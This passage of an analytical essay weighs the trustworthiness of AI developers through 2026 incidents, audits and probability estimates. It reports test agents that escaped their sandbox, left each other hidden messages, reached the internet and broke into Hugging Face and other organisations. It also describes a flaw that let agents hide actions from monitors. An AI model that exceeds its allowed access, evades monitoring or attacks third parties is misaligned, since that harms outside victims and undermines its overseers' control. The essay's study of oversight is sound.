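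Anthropic deserves credit for changing the policy openly instead of quietly breaking it. But anyone who had relied on the pledge lost the same protection either way. An estimate of whether a developer will do what it promised should therefore include the chance that it will withdraw the promise first. Suppose a company withdraws 30 per cent of its burdensome promises before they fall due and keeps 90 per cent of the rest. It can truthfully claim to keep nine in ten of the promises that fall due, but it will keep only 63 per cent of those it made.

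### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, on a test of hacking skills. Many had got stuck and were looking for a way to cheat.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account of what happened:

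| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a software store inside OpenAI, which becomes their message board |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through the same store |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security staff start work on the store, and later rebuild it and restart the tests |
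| 8 July | Agents have a new message board and internet access again |
| 10–12 July | Agents find leaked passwords and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although another team had seen activity on it more than a month earlier. This is strong evidence against OpenAI's competence at containing its models at the time. It is weaker evidence about the company's motives, since a well-meaning company can also fail to pass on a warning.

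OpenAI went public only a day after it made the connection, but silence would have been risky because Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion by itself and told law enforcement (Fortune, 2026). An untrustworthy company that expected investigators to trace the attack would also have confessed. If 95 per cent of trustworthy companies and 70 per cent of untrustworthy ones would have confessed, the likelihood ratio in favour of trustworthiness is only about 1.4.

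The longer account OpenAI published on 26 August is better evidence of honesty, because in it the company admitted that its staff had seen warning signs in late May, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company that wanted to hide its failures would not have looked for so many. However, the notices came from a review that began only after the July breach, so some of those organisations may have waited a long time to hear.

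### Anthropic's breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. Gioino (2026) recounts in *We can't trust them completely* that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had been running the models without the safeguards it uses on public versions.

Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, when journalists and politicians were already asking whether other developers had the same problem. That made the problem easier to admit. But if none of the three victims had traced the intrusions to Anthropic, the company could probably have kept them secret, and an untrustworthy company would have been tempted to. In that case, its admission would be better evidence of honesty than OpenAI's first announcement. Even an honest company, though, cannot give prompt warnings if it takes three months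 to learn that its models have attacked somebody.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, concluded from these incidents that the tests companies publish may not represent how they use their models internally. He told reporters that outsiders "can't trust them completely" on safety. His concern about this evidence applies even when developers act in good faith, because a developer can honestly report that a model was safe with its safeguards on and then run it with them off.

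### What the pauses cost

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also tightened its security and extended its monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it "incurred great cost" but gave no figure. Other research and work on customer products continued.

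The new defences failed on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused again for 11 days and had teams of agents try to escape from the repaired system. They found ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming on 1 October. The company said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

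The first pause was a costly signal of OpenAI's trustworthiness, but a fairly weak one. OpenAI had just suffered a very public failure, and pausing made a second one far less likely, so a company that cared only about its reputation might have paused too. If 90 per cent of trustworthy developers and 60 per cent of untrustworthy ones would pause for two weeks after such a breach, the pause has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a 50 per cent credence that the developer is trustworthy to 60 per cent.

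OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is probably stronger evidence of trustworthiness. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up the sales from a new model over a fault customers had not yet seen. If 70 per cent of trustworthy developers and 25 per cent of untrustworthy ones would do that, the likelihood ratio is 2.8, and the same 50 per cent prior rises to 74 per cent.

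Multiplying these two ratios would be a mistake because the same public scrutiny encouraged both decisions. Even a self-interested company would want to avoid releasing a model that might attack its customers' suppliers. A long delay when nobody was watching would be a much better test, but outsiders are unlikely to learn of one.

### What the developers stand to gain and lose

The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was above $40 billion ahead of a planned public share sale. In September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A serious incident could therefore cost OpenAI far more than any fine, which gives it a strong reason to prevent one.

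The same money also gives the developer a reason to hide a risk. A company about to sell shares is in some ways like the investment fund that planned to sell the water company in three years, because bad news that comes out after the sale hurts someone else. Securities law discourages this by letting investors sue over misleading statements. But it protects investors better than the public, and a risk that falls mostly on the public might not affect the share price much.

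Developers most often cite competition as their reason for not slowing down alone. According to experts cited by Fortune, a company that did so would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, so developers want government-backed rules that apply to everyone and let outsiders verify a slowdown. Supporting such rules is less risky competitively than stopping alone, so it is modest evidence of good motives. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's audit law, and in September it backed the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law on outside assessment. A developer could support both measures because it wants more safety or because it prefers one predictable set of rules.

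Fines are small compared with these sums. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report a serious incident, and Illinois will be able to charge up to $3 million per violation. At $40 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $3 million in about 40 minutes. Suppose hiding an incident would save a company $100 million, but the company would lose that saving and pay a $1 million fine if it were caught. By the earlier formula, the fine alone would deter it only if the chance of discovery were above 99 per cent. Most of the deterrence therefore has to come from lost customers and lawsuits.

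Both companies also have unusual governance. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of its directors. These arrangements give people who don't profit from growth the legal power to overrule those who do. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors objected. A board's legal power to stop a company is therefore poor evidence that it could do so when employees and investors stand to lose a lot.

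### Who checks the developers

Brundage (2026) and many co-authors warned in January that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Since then, companies and governments have proposed several kinds of outside check. The Gujarat experiment suggests asking, for each proposal, who picks the auditor and who pays.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days on site and took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. But they depended on OpenAI in other ways. It paid for the large amount of AI use they needed to read the agents' records, limited them to about a week of activity, and could not let them question the model mainly responsible, which it had locked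 away. Critics objected that OpenAI could redact the report. METR has disclosed that free access to companies' products gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Even so, this kind of access can reveal things a company would not have announced. In October METR and Redwood reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

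Anthropic has gone further, announcing in September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Evaluators who work there for months may hear about warnings that never reached management, rather than seeing only what the developer has prepared for a four-day visit. But NPR found that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies as part of a separate business relationship, and that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict. This makes Accenture's independence questionable, since it might lose more by annoying Anthropic than by missing a fault.

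The White House accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary. On 3 December the White House said the signatories had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Each company hires its own auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system.

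An Illinois law requires yearly audits of developers with revenue above $500 million whose models exceed a set amount of training computation. The governor signed it in July 2026, it takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Developers must send the audits to a state agency and the attorney general, as Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315* explains. A false report to a state is riskier than a false press release. However, the audits check compliance with the law, which largely means publishing a safety framework and following it, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

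| Check | Who picks the evaluator | Access | Who gets the findings | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | Six days on site, limited records | The public | OpenAI |
| White House accord | Each company | For each company to agree with its auditor | The company, with a review by its board | The company |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | The developer, which must use an independent auditor | Enough to check compliance with the law | State officials | The attorney general, who can seek fines |
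| Proposed SAFE AI Act | The federal government | Government staff inside the company | The federal government | The Commerce Secretary, who could block a release |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Gujarat's reform, because the developer would neither choose nor employ the evaluator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it in December with two other federal bills, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act, which would rely on independent organisations to do the testing. None of the three has become law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Politicians can also interfere with government evaluators. Until October the Trump administration blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

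Testing is also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a harder version of one hacking test would require his company to buy details of unpublished software flaws. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. If only developers can afford good tests, evaluators will keep depending on developers. One way to avoid this would be a levy on all developers, paid into a central fund as in Gujarat.

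Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own, and that rules should require developers to fix the faults testers find (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). In October, 463 experts from 34 countries called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models and keep a register of failures. They wanted companies to be required to report failures and the reports to become public eventually (dpa-AFX, *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*). Such a register would let outsiders count failures, which they mostly lack the records to do now.

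### Would OpenAI report a serious incident within a month?

A narrow claim is easier to judge than a developer's general trustworthiness. An example is the claim that if an OpenAI model breaks into another organisation's systems next year, OpenAI will tell that organisation or a public authority within a month of the break-in.

For this to happen, OpenAI must detect the break-in in time, its staff must tell someone who can act on it, and that person must decide to report it. The following estimates are rough, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones.

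- **Detection, 85 per cent.** OpenAI took about ten days to trace the July breach and has since expanded its monitoring. But METR and Redwood found a way for agents to avoid the monitoring, and nobody outside has confirmed the repair.
- **Passing it on, 90 per cent.** The warning in late May did not reach the right people. After the July breach, staff are more likely to recognise the next one.
- **Reporting, 90 per cent.** OpenAI reported the July breach a day after tracing it, but Hugging Face already knew of the intrusion.

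If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of a report within a month is

0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 69 per cent

More pessimistic estimates of 70, 80 and 80 per cent for the three figures would give 45 per cent, while optimistic estimates of 95, 95 and 97 per cent would give 88 per cent.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the definition of a critical safety incident centres on stolen model weights, physical harm, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. A break-in that only exposed some data might not qualify. The 15-day deadline also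 runs from discovery, so it does not help if OpenAI fails to notice an incident.

Under a perfectionist standard, nobody should rely on the claim, because nothing rules out a late report. The same is true of every other developer, so the standard doesn't help in choosing between them.

Under the probabilistic standard, the answer depends on who is relying on the report. Suppose a small web-hosting company has a 5 per cent chance of such a break-in next year, and a late warning would cost it $2 million more than a prompt one. If it relies on OpenAI, its expected loss from late warnings is 0.05 × 0.31 × $2 million, or about $31,000. Monitoring that would catch any break-in at once costs $40,000 a year, so it does slightly better by relying on OpenAI. Its trust threshold is 60 per cent. A hospital group with the same chance of a break-in, but $20 million to lose from a late warning, has an expected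 loss of about $310,000 and a threshold of 96 per cent. It should buy the monitoring, as a perfectionist would.

New evidence could change the estimate:

| What changes | Detection | Passing it on | Reporting | Chance of a report within a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 90% | 90% | 69% |
| Outside evaluators confirm that the new monitoring works | 97% | 95% | 90% | 83% |
| Fines become large enough to matter | 85% | 90% | 98% | 75% |
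| The victim would be unlikely ever to trace the break-in | 85% | 90% | 60% | 46% |
| Evidence emerges that OpenAI deliberately hid an earlier incident | 85% | 90% | 40% | 31% |

In the last two cases the hosting company should stop relying on OpenAI. None of the changes would be enough for the hospital group. Even if OpenAI were certain to report everything its managers knew about, the chance would be only 77 per cent, because the managers might not find out in time.

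The chance also depends on how the claim is worded. If the month began when OpenAI's staff first noticed the break-in, the calculation would no longer include detection, and the chance would rise to 81 per cent. A developer could truthfully advertise that higher figure, but it would be no use to a hospital whose intruder nobody had noticed.

OpenAI could replace much of this guesswork by publishing, for each of the more than 100 organisations it has notified, the dates when the incident happened, when OpenAI's staff noticed it, and when OpenAI told the organisation. If 90 out of 100 had heard within a month of the incident, the promise-keeping formula would give an 89 per cent chance that the next one will too. If only 40 had, the chance would be 40 per cent, and the hosting company should buy the monitoring.
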